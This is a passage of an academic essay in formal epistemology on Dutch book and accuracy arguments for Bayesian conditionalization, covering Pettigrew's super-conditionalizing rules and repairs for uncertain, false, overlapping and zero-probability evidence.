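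The demand also fits poorly with subjective Bayesianism, which is very permissive about priors. Two people with no evidence may rationally start with quite different credences, yet each then has only one permissible response to anything they learn. Pettigrew thinks Bayesians tolerate this contrast because the same kinds of argument seem to support both freedom about priors and strictness about updating. Bayesians have a problem if those arguments support the strictness only when we assume from the start that there is one right response.

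### The hurricane example in full

If Condi, the meteorologist, conditionalizes on her friend's answer about Florida, she divides her credence 75/25 between the two remaining towns. Pettigrew's rule R3 instead allows her to divide it only 70/30 or 80/20, whichever answer she gets.

The gambler's earlier trick was to sell her a ticket on "Panama City or Mobile" and buy it back for less. Against R3, this works only if she chooses 70/30. If she chooses 80/20, she won't sell the ticket for less than 0.80, so the gambler must either buy it back at a loss or risk paying 1.

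No other scheme is certain to work either. We can see why by weighting each of the two posteriors for "yes" by 0.4 and each of the two for "no" by 0.1.

| Answer and posterior | Panama City | Pensacola | Mobile | Biloxi | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 70/30 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Yes, 80/20 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No, 70/30 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| No, 80/20 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
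| Total | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |

The totals are Condi's prior. Consider a second meteorologist whose prior credences are the entries in the table, and who will learn which row is true and conditionalize on it. If she learns that the first row is true, her credence in Panama City becomes 0.28/0.40 = 0.70, and the other rows likewise give her the posteriors that R3 allows. Because she conditionalizes, no Dutch strategy works against her, even one in which the gambler's second offer depends on the row. Her prices for bets on the hurricane are the same as Condi's, both before and after the call, so any strategy that worked against Condi would work against her too. Therefore no Dutch strategy works against Condi.

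Rule R4 allows both posteriors after "no" but only 70/30 after "yes". This small change is enough to expose Condi. The average can't give both Panama City 0.60 and Pensacola 0.20, because the first requires the one Florida posterior to have a weight of 0.60/0.70, or about 0.86, and the second requires a weight of 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

The gambler can exploit this with a contract that pays its holder 3 if the hurricane hit Panama City and obliges the holder to pay 7 if it hit Pensacola. Today it is worth 0.60 × 3 − 0.20 × 7 = 0.40 to Condi. After "yes" it will be worth 0.70 × 3 − 0.30 × 7 = 0, and after "no" it will also be worth 0, because neither Florida town was hit. So he sells it to her today for 0.39 and buys it back after the answer for 0.01, and she loses 0.38 wherever the hurricane went. Under R3 she might have moved to 80/20 after "yes". The contract would then have been worth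 1.00 to her, and she would have refused to sell it for 0.01.

### Super-conditionalizing rules

Pettigrew calls rules like R3 super-conditionalizing. The definition uses extensions of the prior c to a probability c* that also covers propositions of the form "I learn Eᵢ and respond by adopting c′". A rule is strongly super-conditionalizing for c if, for some such c*, each of these propositions has a credence above 0 and each allowed posterior c′ is the result of conditionalizing c* on the corresponding proposition. It is weakly super-conditionalizing if, for some such c*, the second condition holds for every posterior whose adoption has a credence above 0. The other posteriors can be anything.

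Pettigrew's Lemma 2 restates this without c*. A rule is weakly super-conditionalizing exactly when there are non-negative weights on its allowed posteriors, adding up to 1, such that

- every posterior with a weight above 0 is certain of the evidence it responds to;
- the weighted average of the posteriors is the prior.

The strong version requires every weight to be above 0. The table shows how to get c* from the weights. Its entry for a world and a posterior is the posterior's weight times the posterior's credence in that world. To get the weights back from c*, we set each posterior's weight equal to the credence c* gives to adopting that posterior.

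The requirement of certainty excludes rules that averaging alone would allow. In the bill example, the agent who moved every credence halfway had posteriors that averaged to the prior, but remained unsure whether the committee had endorsed the bill even after learning that it had.

Theorem 3 connects these definitions to sure loss. When a rule allows several posteriors, the gambler may look at both the evidence and the posterior the agent has adopted before making his second offer. For a strong strategy, the agent must lose in every world, whichever allowed posterior she adopts. The theorem then has three parts:

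- A rule that is not even weakly super-conditionalizing is open to a strong Dutch strategy.
- A weakly super-conditionalizing rule is not open to a strong one.
- A strongly super-conditionalizing rule is not open to a weak one either.

In the first part, Pettigrew claims only a weak strategy and "possibly" a strong one, because his definition of a strong strategy fixes the second offer in advance. With the corrected definition, we can drop the "possibly". If a rule isn't weakly super-conditionalizing, the prior is not an average of those posteriors that are certain of their evidence. As with R4, there is a contract that is worth more to the agent today than it will be under any of those posteriors. The gambler sells it to her today and buys it back for less if she adopts one of them. If she adopts a posterior that leaves some doubt about the evidence, he can take as much as he likes. She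 will accept any loss in the worlds where the evidence is true in return for a large enough prize in worlds where it is false, which he will never have to pay.

A small addition to the conditionalizing rule shows how the weak version differs from the strong. Suppose that Condi may conditionalize or, after a "yes", adopt a posterior with only 0.90 credence that the hurricane hit Florida. The extra posterior can have a weight of 0, so the rule is weakly super-conditionalizing. Because she may conditionalize, no gambler can be sure of a profit. But a gambler can wait to see which posterior she adopts. If it is the extra one, he buys a ticket on Florida from her for 0.91, and she loses 0.09. Otherwise he does nothing.

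Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, uses the same averaging condition to study experiences that people can't put into words. Someone who glimpses a piece of furniture in a dim room may change her credences about its colour without having learned any proposition in which she had a credence. Huttegger proves that a shift from a prior to one of several posteriors could have come from conditionalizing, in some richer set of propositions, exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors. His result has no requirement of certainty, because the agent's own credences need not cover the evidence. (The martingale condition, which requires the current prediction to equal the expected value of the next one, is also an averaging condition.)

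This suggests a sensible interpretation of R3. Perhaps Condi's friend will sound more worried if the hurricane hit one town than if it hit the other, and the friend's tone will move Condi to 70/30 or 80/20 without her being able to say why. In the table, she adopts 80/20 in 53 per cent (0.32/0.60) of the cases where the hurricane hit Panama City, but in only 40 per cent (0.08/0.20) of those where it hit Pensacola. Her response would then give some information about which town was hit.

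If she chooses by tossing a fair coin, this interpretation doesn't apply. Suppose heads means 70/30, and she has credences about the coin as well as the hurricane. The coin is independent of the weather, so her credence in Panama City given "yes" and heads is 0.75, but she will post 0.70. Her credence in "yes" and heads is 0.40. Lewis's strategy, with "yes" and heads as the evidence, takes 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 from her in every outcome. So R3 is coherent against bets on where the hurricane hit. If the gambler may also bet on how she will respond, its coherence depends on what she thinks her response indicates about the hurricane.

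### What an actual posterior must satisfy

Pettigrew proves (Theorem 4) that if a posterior assigns probability 1 to the evidence, some strongly super-conditionalizing rule allows that posterior.

No Dutch strategy works against an agent whose rule allows either of two posteriors after "yes" and conditionalizes after "no", if the first posterior gives 0.10 to Panama City and 0.90 to Pensacola, and the second gives them 29/30 and 1/30. Suppose Condi has this rule, her friend says "yes", and she adopts the first posterior. Her response looks bizarre, since her prior favoured Panama City by three to one and the answer did nothing to separate the two towns. But the rule's posteriors average back to her prior with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 on the two allowed after "yes" and 0.2 on the one after "no". Panama City gets 0.02 + 0.58 = 0.60, and Pensacola gets 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20.

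The general method is to give the odd posterior a weight so small that it uses up only part of the prior credence in each world, and to design the other posteriors to use up the rest. But if the prior gives a world 0, there is nothing to use up. The theorem therefore needs a further condition, which Pettigrew doesn't state: the posterior must give no credence to anything the prior rules out. Huttegger describes the corresponding result for a single posterior, due to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A posterior c′ could have come from a prior c by conditionalizing, in some richer set of propositions, if and only if there is a number B such that c′(w) is at most B × c(w) in every world w. With finitely many worlds, this just means that c′ is 0 wherever c is. (A strongly super-conditionalizing rule also requires every possible piece of evidence to have a positive prior credence.)

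Whether a gambler can take money from an agent who violates the extra condition depends on whether she accepts trades she considers merely fair. Suppose Condi's prior gives Pensacola 0, and her rule allows her either to conditionalize or to adopt a posterior that gives Pensacola 0.90. If she accepts merely fair trades, the gambler can get a ticket on Pensacola from her today for free and sell it back for 0.90 if she adopts the second posterior. If she insists on being paid even a penny for the ticket, she might conditionalize and keep the penny. Pettigrew's definition counts only choices that the agent strictly prefers, so getting the ticket for free and selling it back isn't even a weak Dutch strategy by that definition.

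Theorem 4 undermines the attempts to get from rules to behaviour. According to one, people should update as if they were following a rule they could rationally have endorsed. If avoiding sure loss is enough to make a rule permissible, Condi's move to 0.10 and 0.90 meets this standard. The gambler can prove that she made a mistake only if he can also show that she should have had a deterministic rule.

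### Symmetry and the order of evidence

Pettigrew points out that R. I. G. Hughes and Bas van Fraassen's argument for conditionalizing also assumes a single posterior, so it can't supply the missing premise. They derived conditionalizing from the symmetry principle that how people respond to evidence shouldn't depend on how finely they divide up the possibilities. They also assumed that posteriors are probabilities and give the evidence probability 1. A rule that allows Condi to become certain of any town consistent with the answer satisfies all their assumptions except the single posterior. It is also strongly super-conditionalizing, since her prior is the average of the four certainties with weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05.

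One might object that this rule makes the prior irrelevant to which posteriors are allowed. Pettigrew therefore constructs a milder rule, which mixes the conditionalizing posterior, given weight c(E), with certainty in a single world. In Condi's case, c(E) is 0.80 for a "yes", so she may move to 80/20 or to 60/40. The milder rule responds smoothly to changes in the prior. It leaves the agent's credences unchanged if she was already certain of the evidence, and it never excludes a possibility that the evidence leaves open.

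Pettigrew does find one condition that would rule out plans allowing more than one posterior. It requires that someone who learns E and then "E and F" always end up with the same set of allowed posteriors as someone who learns F and then "E and F", whatever choices they make on the way. Suppose F is a tautology, so that "E and F" is equivalent to E. Learning F changes nothing, so the second person may adopt any posterior that the rule allows after E. The first person has already picked one of these, and learning E again leaves it unchanged. The two sets can match only if the rule allows just one posterior after E.

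Pettigrew thinks this condition may be too strong, and I see no reason for a defender of open-ended plans to accept it. Someone who thinks that evidence can allow more than one response will naturally expect an early choice to limit later ones. A weaker condition requires only that the two people be able to reach the same posterior by some sequence of choices, and Pettigrew's milder rule satisfies it.

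### Arguments from expected value and accuracy

Several other arguments for conditionalizing do not involve a gambler. Leonard Savage, I. J. Good and Peter Brown each contributed to one based on expected practical value. In this argument, the agent will face a decision after learning the evidence, and the best updating rule is the one that leads to choices with the highest expected value under the prior.

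Suppose that after the call, someone offers Condi a ticket on "Panama City or Mobile" for 0.72. If she conditionalizes, she will value it at 0.75 and buy it. If she follows the rule that always gives 70/30, she will turn it down. By her present credences, buying has an expected gain of 0.03, so she expects to do better by conditionalizing. She can't be sure of doing better, because if the hurricane hit Pensacola, she would be better off without the ticket.

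The general proof considers each possible piece of evidence Eᵢ separately. To evaluate in advance the choice she would make after learning Eᵢ, supposing that Eᵢ is true, the agent uses her current credences conditional on Eᵢ, c(·|Eᵢ). If she conditionalizes, she will choose the option that is best by those credences, so no other deterministic rule can have higher expected utility. By Pettigrew's Theorem 5, any rule that doesn't conditionalize has strictly lower expected utility than conditionalizing in at least one decision. This argument involves only one decision, so it doesn't require utility to be linear in money. It does assume that rules should be compared from the standpoint of the prior, which the sure-loss argument does not assume.

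Hilary Greaves and David Wallace replaced practical value with accuracy in *Justifying conditionalization* (2006). They proved that, under certain conditions, conditionalizing is the only rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good it is to have given credences in a given world. The main condition in Pettigrew's version is strict propriety, which means that an agent with credence p in a proposition expects p, and no other number, to score best. Squared error, the square of the difference between a credence and the truth value (1 or 0), is strictly proper, with lower scores being better. An agent with credence p expects a credence of x to have a squared error of p(1 − p) + (x − p)², which is lowest when x is p. If Condi plans to have a credence of 0.70 in Panama City after "yes" instead of 0.75, she expects an extra error of 0.05² = 0.0025.

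This argument also uses the prior to compare rules, but its assumptions are about how to measure accuracy rather than about betting. R. A. Briggs and Pettigrew don't use the prior to make this comparison. They add the accuracy of the prior to that of the posterior, and prove that if a deterministic rule doesn't conditionalize, some other prior and rule have greater total accuracy in every world.

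For example, under Condi's always-70/30 rule, her credence in "Panama City or Mobile" is 0.75 before the call and will be 0.70 after it. If her credence were 0.725 at both times, her total squared error would fall from 0.1525 to 0.15125 if the proposition is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.05125 if it is false. This argument resembles the sure-loss argument, with accuracy in place of money, but it requires a strictly proper measure of accuracy and assumes that accuracy adds up across times and propositions.

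These results concern plans and dispositions. *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings* (Rooyakkers 2025) reports that most of the literature finds no good argument from epistemic value for the norm about how people actually update. Its own results about plans for all-or-nothing beliefs also assume that each piece of evidence leads to exactly one set of beliefs.

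### Scoring a rule with several posteriors

Under a deterministic rule, each world determines a single posterior, which determines the score. R3 has no single score in a world where the hurricane hit Panama City, because Condi might have updated to 70/30 or to 80/20. Pettigrew considers two ways of dealing with this.

Fine-grained scoring divides each world according to the posterior the agent adopts, and scores that posterior. The prior might not include credences about which posterior the agent will adopt, so Pettigrew counts a rule as permissible if some extension of the prior gives it an expected score at least as high as any other rule's. Every super-conditionalizing rule passes this test, whether the score is practical (Theorem 6) or epistemic, because the agent is conditionalizing relative to the extension c*.

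Coarse-grained scoring keeps the original worlds and scores a rule by averaging over the posteriors it allows. Pettigrew weights the posteriors by the objective chance that the agent will adopt each one if the rule is a disposition (Theorem 7), and equally if it is a plan that doesn't specify chances (Theorem 8). With either weighting, the expected result of conditionalizing, calculated from the prior, is at least as good as that of any other rule in every decision, and strictly better in some.

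The two methods can disagree about whether R3 is better or worse than conditionalizing. Suppose the answer is "yes", Condi is equally likely to adopt either posterior, and someone offers her a ticket on Panama City for 0.72.

| Expected score after "yes" | Conditionalizing | R3, fine-grained | R3, coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the ticket | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| Squared error for Panama City | 0.1875 | 0.185 | 0.19 |

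Condi buys the ticket only if she goes to 80/20. The fine-grained column uses the credences in the earlier table, where Panama City has a probability of 0.80 when she goes to 80/20, so she gains 0.08 half the time. In the coarse-grained column, the probability is 0.75 whichever posterior she adopts, so she gains only 0.03 half the time.

Coarse-grained scoring restores conditionalizing because it uses the same weights in every world where a given piece of evidence is true. This amounts to assuming that the agent picks a posterior at random, so that the choice carries no information about the world beyond the evidence. An agent with prior c then evaluates every allowed posterior by c(·|Eᵢ), and only c(·|Eᵢ) itself is best in every decision.

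The accuracy-dominance argument depends in the same way on whether scoring is coarse-grained or fine-grained. With coarse-grained scoring, replacing 70/30 and 80/20 with 75/25 lowers the average squared error for Panama City by 0.0025 whether or not the hurricane hit it, and the general result again favours conditionalizing. With fine-grained scoring, dominance is an even weaker constraint than sure loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.10 in A, will learn nothing, and plans to move to either 0.11 or 1. She faces a sure loss, because a gambler can buy a ticket on A from her for 0.10 today and sell it back for at least 0.11 tomorrow. But no other prior and rule are more accurate in every case. If A is false and she moves to 0.11, an alternative prior and posterior can be more accurate than hers only if both are below 0.15. Their total squared error is then above 1.4 if A is true, while hers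 is only 0.81 if she has moved to 1.

Pettigrew considers coarse-grained scoring reasonable, but he notes that defenders of conditionalizing need this kind of scoring to be mandatory. If fine-grained scoring is also permissible, so are the rules that pass its test, and he knows of no argument against fine-grained scoring. The coin example suggests a partial answer. If Condi chooses at random and knows it, she should not use an extended prior in which her choice is evidence of where the hurricane hit. Her own credences then favour conditionalizing even with fine-grained scoring. But if she doesn't know what will determine which posterior she adopts, these arguments don't require her to treat it as chance.

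## What the theorems assume about evidence

Condi's evidence has the same four features however many posteriors her rule allows. Her friend gives one of two mutually exclusive answers, the answer is true, she becomes certain of it, and she gave it a positive credence beforehand. Real evidence often lacks at least one of these features. In most such cases, someone has proved a modified theorem that still supports conditionalizing or something close to it. The exception is overlapping evidence, for which conditionalizing can itself lead to a sure loss.

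### Uncertain evidence

In Richard Jeffrey's standard example, someone sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident, but not certain, that it is green. Lewis's strategy cannot be used here, because the gambler returns to bet again only when the agent has become certain of some proposition E.

Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that move the credences in a partition E₁, …, Eₙ to new values ε₁, …, εₙ and have no other direct effect. The new credence in any A is

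c(A|E₁)ε₁ + … + c(A|Eₙ)εₙ.

Suppose the viewer starts with credence 0.5 in green and 0.5 in blue. Her credence that the cloth is cotton is 0.8 given green and 0.2 given blue, so it is 0.5 overall. If the glimpse raises her credence in green to 0.7, her credence in cotton becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. When one of the ε's is 1, Jeffrey's rule is the same as conditionalizing.

Skyrms defended the rule with a sure-loss argument that Gallow sets out in two stages. The viewer first glimpses the cloth, then learns its colour when someone turns on the light. Lewis's theorem covers the second stage. If the cloth is green, her new credence in cotton must equal the credence in cotton conditional on green that she had just after the glimpse. Suppose the glimpse itself lowers that conditional credence from 0.8 to 0.6. Before the glimpse, the gambler sells her a called-off ticket on cotton given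 green for 0.80. If the light shows a green cloth, he buys the ticket back for 0.60. She loses 0.20 if the cloth is green and nothing if it is blue, and a side bet on the colour makes the loss certain. To avoid this, she must keep her credences conditional on each colour fixed when the glimpse changes her credences in the colours. Averaging these conditional credences, weighted by her new credences in the colours, gives Jeffrey's rule. Skyrms also proved that, in this two-stage setting, nobody can exploit an agent who follows the rule.

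Gallow points out that often nobody turns on the light, so the argument also needs the premise that the viewer has reason to respond to the glimpse alone as she would if the second stage were coming.

The gambler must also know which way the conditional credence will move. Suppose two glimpses are equally likely. One moves the viewer's credence in green to 0.7 and her credence in cotton given green to 0.74, while the other moves them to 0.3 and 0.94. If the cloth is green, the probabilities of the two glimpses are 0.7 and 0.3, so her credence in cotton given green averages 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.80. If her credence in cotton given blue stays at 0.2, her posteriors average to her prior, and no gambler can be sure of a profit, for the same reason that none could exploit Condi's rule R3. The viewer has departed from Jeffrey's rule, but perhaps sensibly, since a glimpse can reveal something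 about texture as well as colour. In *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, Rescorla (2022) excludes such cases when discussing Skyrms's argument by assuming that once the viewer learns the colour, her credences are her original ones conditional on that colour.

Jeffrey did not think uncertain evidence was unusual. According to his "radical probabilism", beliefs need not rest on certainties. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, quotes Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Jeffrey's rule still requires a partition on which the experience acts, but Skyrms, in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, assumes no model of belief change. He derives the martingale condition by applying coherence to the agent's credences about her own future credences. In the example with two glimpses, the expected credence in green is 0.5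 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, which is the viewer's initial credence. Zabell, in *It All Adds Up*, connects this work with the literature on finitely additive probability, including the theorem of Lane and Sudderth.

### False evidence

People also become certain of things that are false. Someone might read a mistaken report that the committee has endorsed the bill and never doubt it. In an article first published in 2020, Rescorla noted that the usual proofs assume this doesn't happen.

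*An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization* (Staffel and De Bona 2023) gives a numerical example of what goes wrong. An agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "A and E", so conditionalizing on E would give her a credence of 0.5 in A. She plans to post 0.40 instead. Today the gambler sells her a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if A and E are both true, and another for 0.08 that pays 0.40 if E is false. If they both become certain of E, he buys a ticket on A from her for 0.40.

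| What is true | Ticket on "A and E" | Ticket on "not E" | Ticket on A sold tomorrow | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | +0.60 | −0.08 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| E but not A | −0.40 | −0.08 | +0.40 | −0.08 |
| A but not E | −0.40 | +0.32 | −0.60 | −0.68 |
| Neither | −0.40 | +0.32 | +0.40 | +0.32 |

If E is true, she loses 0.08 as Lewis intended. But if she and the gambler are both wrong about E, she might gain 0.32.

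Rescorla's repair makes tomorrow's deal a called-off bet on A given E. The agent is certain of E, so she asks the same price for it as for an ordinary ticket on A. If E is false, the deal is void, and she is left with −0.40 + 0.32 = −0.08. The gambler must also offer this deal if the agent becomes certain that E is false. She will accept because she expects it to be void. Without it, she could gain from the first ticket if E were true after all.

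The repaired strategy amounts to a single contract. Its holder receives 0.60 if A and E are both true, pays 0.40 if E is true and A is false, and otherwise neither pays nor receives anything. Today the contract is worth 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.08 to the agent. It will be worth 0.4 × 0.60 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0 to her if she becomes certain of E, and also 0 if she becomes certain that E is false. The gambler sells her the contract for 0.08 and later takes it back for nothing. After that, what they owe each other doesn't depend on whether E is true.

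Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, bases a general theorem on this kind of trade. His Weak General Reflection Principle requires the prior to be a weighted average of the posteriors the agent might have, however she might come to have them. It is related to van Fraassen's Reflection principle, which some authors find implausible, as Rescorla (2016) notes in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. If the prior is not such a weighted average, the gambler can sell the agent a contract and buy it back for less, as he did against Condi's rule R4. If it is, no strategy can make her lose in every combination of a world and a posterior. An agent who satisfies a stronger principle, which requires every weight to be positive, is also safe from weak Dutch strategies.

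Conditionalizing follows in a few lines. Suppose the propositions E₁, …, Eₙ exclude one another, and each posterior cᵢ is certain of its own Eᵢ. Let λᵢ be the weight on cᵢ. Only cⱼ gives any credence to Eⱼ, so averaging the posteriors gives

c(Eⱼ) = λⱼ and c(X and Eⱼ) = λⱼ × cⱼ(X).

So cⱼ(X) = c(X and Eⱼ)/c(Eⱼ) whenever c(Eⱼ) is above 0. The derivation does not assume that Eⱼ is true when the agent becomes certain of it. Pettigrew also proves that an agent's prior and posteriors violate the weak principle if and only if they are accuracy dominated, meaning that some other prior and set of posteriors would be more accurate in every combination of world and posterior.

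A simpler response to false evidence would be to ignore any world the agent has ruled out. After becoming certain of E, the agent in the table would then count only the first two rows and consider herself sure to lose. Staffel and De Bona think the resulting argument is weak. A sensible agent knows that she sometimes becomes certain of falsehoods, and may wonder whether conditionalizing is a good policy then too. Rescorla and Pettigrew answer this question with theorems that hold in all the worlds she started with.

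### Overlapping evidence

Overlapping evidence is a more serious problem than false evidence, which requires only a better choice of bets. Gallow imagines a psychologist's experiment with an object that may be a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Suppose the agent has credence 1/3 in each. She knows that she will learn either that the object is green or that it is a sphere, and nothing more. Both propositions are true of a green sphere, so they don't form a partition.

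If she conditionalizes, her credence in a green sphere will rise to 1/2 whichever of the two she learns. The gambler buys a ticket on "green sphere" from her today for 1/3 and sells it back to her afterwards for 1/2, so she is certain to lose 1/6. Her credences violate the principle in the previous section, because two posteriors of 1/2 can't average to 1/3.

Other plans are safe. Let x be any number from 0 to 1/3, and suppose she plans to have these credences in a green sphere:

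- after learning that it is green, x/(1/3 + x);
- after learning that it is a sphere, (1/3 − x)/(2/3 − x).

With x = 1/6, she stays at 1/3 in either case. With x = 0, she moves to 0 if she learns "green" and to 1/2 if she learns "sphere". We can interpret x as a credence that the object is a green sphere and that she will learn its colour. The conditionalizing plan is not safe. Under each safe plan, which of the two things she learned counts as further evidence, as in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a contestant has to consider how the host chooses which door to open.

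This suggests that she should conditionalize on "I learned that it is green" instead of on "it is green". Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield recommend this. Gallow replies that if experience makes her certain of what she has learned, then the fact that she learned it was part of her evidence, and the possible pieces of evidence formed a partition after all. The recommendation helps only if people can always tell exactly what their evidence is, and he argues that they can't.

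He takes one of his reasons from Timothy Williamson. Suppose you glimpse a distant, unmarked clock, and the strongest thing you learn about its hand is that it lies in some interval ending at a point l. You also know that your eyesight is imperfect, so if the hand were exactly at l, you wouldn't have learned that it hadn't passed l. If you could always tell what you had learned, you could conclude that the hand is not at l. But then you would have learned more than the strongest thing you learned, which is impossible.

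Lewis avoided the problem by assuming that evidence specifies the agent's whole course of experience "in full detail". Gallow objects that someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that there are 1,157 stars in view. A more perceptive being might learn the number, but we would be irrational to become certain of it without counting.

Gallow then uses the experiment to argue against the whole sure-loss defence of conditionalizing. Before you enter the room, a truthful friend tells you one of three things: that you will learn "green" or "blue", that you will learn "green" or "sphere", or that you will learn "cube" or "sphere". Suppose that in all three cases your credence in each possible object is 1/3. The first and last pairs are partitions, so by Lewis's theorem you can avoid a sure loss only if you move to 1/2 for a green sphere after learning "green"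 in the first case and after learning "sphere" in the last. If the right response depends only on your prior and what you learn, you must make the same moves in the middle case, but there they lead to a sure loss. So anyone who thinks that rational people never expose themselves to sure losses must accept that the right response to evidence also depends on what else they might have learned, which the usual statement of conditionalizing leaves out.

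Lewis's theorem still applies to any agent who knows that her evidence will come from a partition, but this shows that the theorem does not justify a rule for all evidence. Hild, Schoenfield and Aaron Bronfman limit conditionalizing to partitions, while David Christensen keeps the general rule and denies that exposure to a sure loss over time is irrational. The safe plans for the green sphere make the limited rule more attractive, because they can be sensibly interpreted as responses to how the agent got her evidence.

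Jeffrey's rule has the same difficulty. Suppose a dim light will raise the agent's credence in "green" from 2/3 to 5/6, or a quick touch will raise her credence in "sphere" by the same amount. By Jeffrey's rule, her credence in a green sphere goes from 1/3 to 5/12 either way, and the gambler makes 1/12. Adding propositions about the experience for her to conditionalize on would not help, because, as Gallow notes, Jeffrey's rule is for experiences that supply no such propositions.

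### Evidence with a prior credence of 0

Evidence with prior credence 0 is common when a quantity can take any value in a range. Suppose a machine makes bent coins, and the agent thinks a coin's chance of heads, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. She will learn x exactly and then bet on a toss. Each exact value has prior credence 0, so the ratio formula gives no answer. Learning that x is 0.6 should surely lead her to post 0.60 for heads, but the theorem for finite partitions doesn't require it.

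Rescorla (2017), in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, replaces the ratio with a condition from Kolmogorov. Let q(x) be the price the agent plans to post for heads after learning x. For every range G of values, the planned prices must satisfy

c(heads and x in G) = ∫ q(x) dx over G.

When the values are not equally likely, the integral weights them by the prior. A plan to post x passes the test. For example, both sides are 0.12 for values between 0.5 and 0.7. A plan to post x² fails because the integral over the same range is about 0.073, not 0.12.

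A gambler can exploit the plan to post x² even if the agent gives no exact value of x a positive credence. Today she agrees to buy a ticket on heads from him for x once x is known. The expected price and the expected payoff are both 1/2, so this is fair. She also pays him 1/6 for a contract that pays x − x², which is fair because x − x² averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 between 0 and 1. Once x is known and she has bought the ticket, he buys it back for x². She loses x − x² on the ticket and receives the same amount from the contract, so she is down the 1/6 she paid for the contract, whatever x is and however the coin lands.

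Rescorla proves the general version for countably additive credences. The agent learns the truth about every event in some collection, and her plan gives her a probability for each possible result. If the plan violates the integral condition for any event, she is open to a sure loss. If it satisfies the condition, there is no strategy that gives her a positive probability of loss and no probability of gain. The proof of the converse follows Skyrms's in replacing tomorrow's bets with a conditional bet made today. The integral condition ensures that this bet is worth as much to her now as tomorrow's bets will be on average. (Lane and Sudderth's theorem also concerns averages over infinitely many observations, but doesn't assume countable additivity.)

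Kolmogorov's condition doesn't fully determine the agent's plan. Suppose she plans to post x, except that she will post 0.90 if x is exactly 0.3. This plan still satisfies the condition, because changing the value at a single point doesn't change the integral. A gambler can take 0.60 from her if x is exactly 0.3, but Rescorla doesn't count a loss with probability 0 as a defect. The theorem therefore fixes the plan only up to a set of values with probability 0. Some unusual probability spaces have no suitable plan, though Rescorla thinks these rarely if ever matter in practice.

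The condition also makes the right response to evidence depend on what else the agent could have learned. Suppose a point falls at random on the surface of the earth, and the agent learns that it lies on a particular great circle. If she might have learned any latitude and the circle is the equator, she should regard all parts of it as equally likely. If she might have learned any pair of opposite meridians and the circle is one such pair, she should think the point more likely to be near the equator than near a pole, because meridians converge at the poles. Both circles have the same shape and probability 0. Rescorla accepts that there is no right response until we specify the alternatives. Gallow found the same dependence in overlapping evidence, but here it arises even though the possible pieces of evidence form a partition.

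Rescorla (2023), in *Non-Factive Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, drops both the assumption that the evidence is true and the assumption that it has positive prior credence. A navigator, for example, may become certain of an exact distance from a landmark and be wrong. The same integral condition still separates plans open to a sure loss from plans that are not, provided that the plan preserves the agent's new certainties. If she becomes certain that x is 0.6, her new credences must give that proposition 1. Some plans that satisfy the integral condition don't preserve these certainties, and in some settings every such plan fails to preserve them for some possible evidence. Rescorla argues that the standard models in statistics avoid this problem.

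### Learning about conditionals

The theorems also rely on an assumption about what the evidence and the bets concern. McNamara and Zhang identify it in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*, using a fair die and the sentence "if the die landed low (1, 2 or 3), it landed on 2". Before learning anything about the result, most people would give this sentence a credence of 1/3. After learning that the die landed even, they would give it 1, since 2 is the only low even number. But conditionalizing on evidence with a prior credence of 1/2 can raise a credence of 1/3 to at most (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

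A gambler therefore seems able to exploit this natural response. Today he sells the agent an 11-dollar ticket that pays 25 dollars if the die landed even. He also buys a 10-dollar ticket from her that pays 30 dollars if the die landed even and the conditional is true. If she learns that the die landed even, he sells her a 25-dollar ticket that pays 30 dollars if the conditional is true.

| Deal | Even, conditional true | Even, conditional false | Odd |
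|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "even" bought | +14 | +14 | −11 |
| Ticket on both sold | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Ticket on the conditional bought later | +5 | −25 | no deal |
| Net | −1 | −1 | −1 |

McNamara and Zhang question the loss of 25 in the middle column. The agent is already certain today that if the die landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2. So she can reasonably think that if she is ever offered the last ticket, she will win. In her view, the entry should be +5, which makes the column's net result a gain of 29.

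Lewis's argument assumes that a plan to bet on B after learning A has the same payoffs as a called-off bet on B given A. McNamara and Zhang instead value the plan as a called-off bet on the conditional "if A, then B", given A. They prove that an agent who values plans this way, and whose prices at any one time are coherent, avoids a sure loss over time exactly when her new credence in B after learning A is

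c(A and "if A, then B")/c(A).

They name this rule conditional conditionalization. In the die example, it gives a credence of 1, because the agent was already certain of "if even, then if low, 2". When A and B contain no conditionals, A together with "if A, then B" is equivalent to "A and B" on most theories, so the rule gives the same result as ordinary conditionalizing.

How much this matters depends on whether one can bet on conditionals. If the die lands on 4, it is unclear whether a bet on "if it landed low, it landed on 2" wins, but Pettigrew's framework requires every proposition to be true or false in each world. The ordinary theorem still holds for bets on how the die landed.

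| Assumption | Case where it fails | Repaired theorem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent becomes certain of the evidence | Cloth seen by candlelight | Skyrms: Jeffrey's rule avoids sure loss if the agent later learns which member of the partition is true, and the glimpse affects only the credences in that partition |
| The evidence is true | A mistaken report about the committee | Rescorla: conditionalizing is still required, using a later bet that is void if the evidence is false; Pettigrew: the prior must be an average of the possible posteriors |
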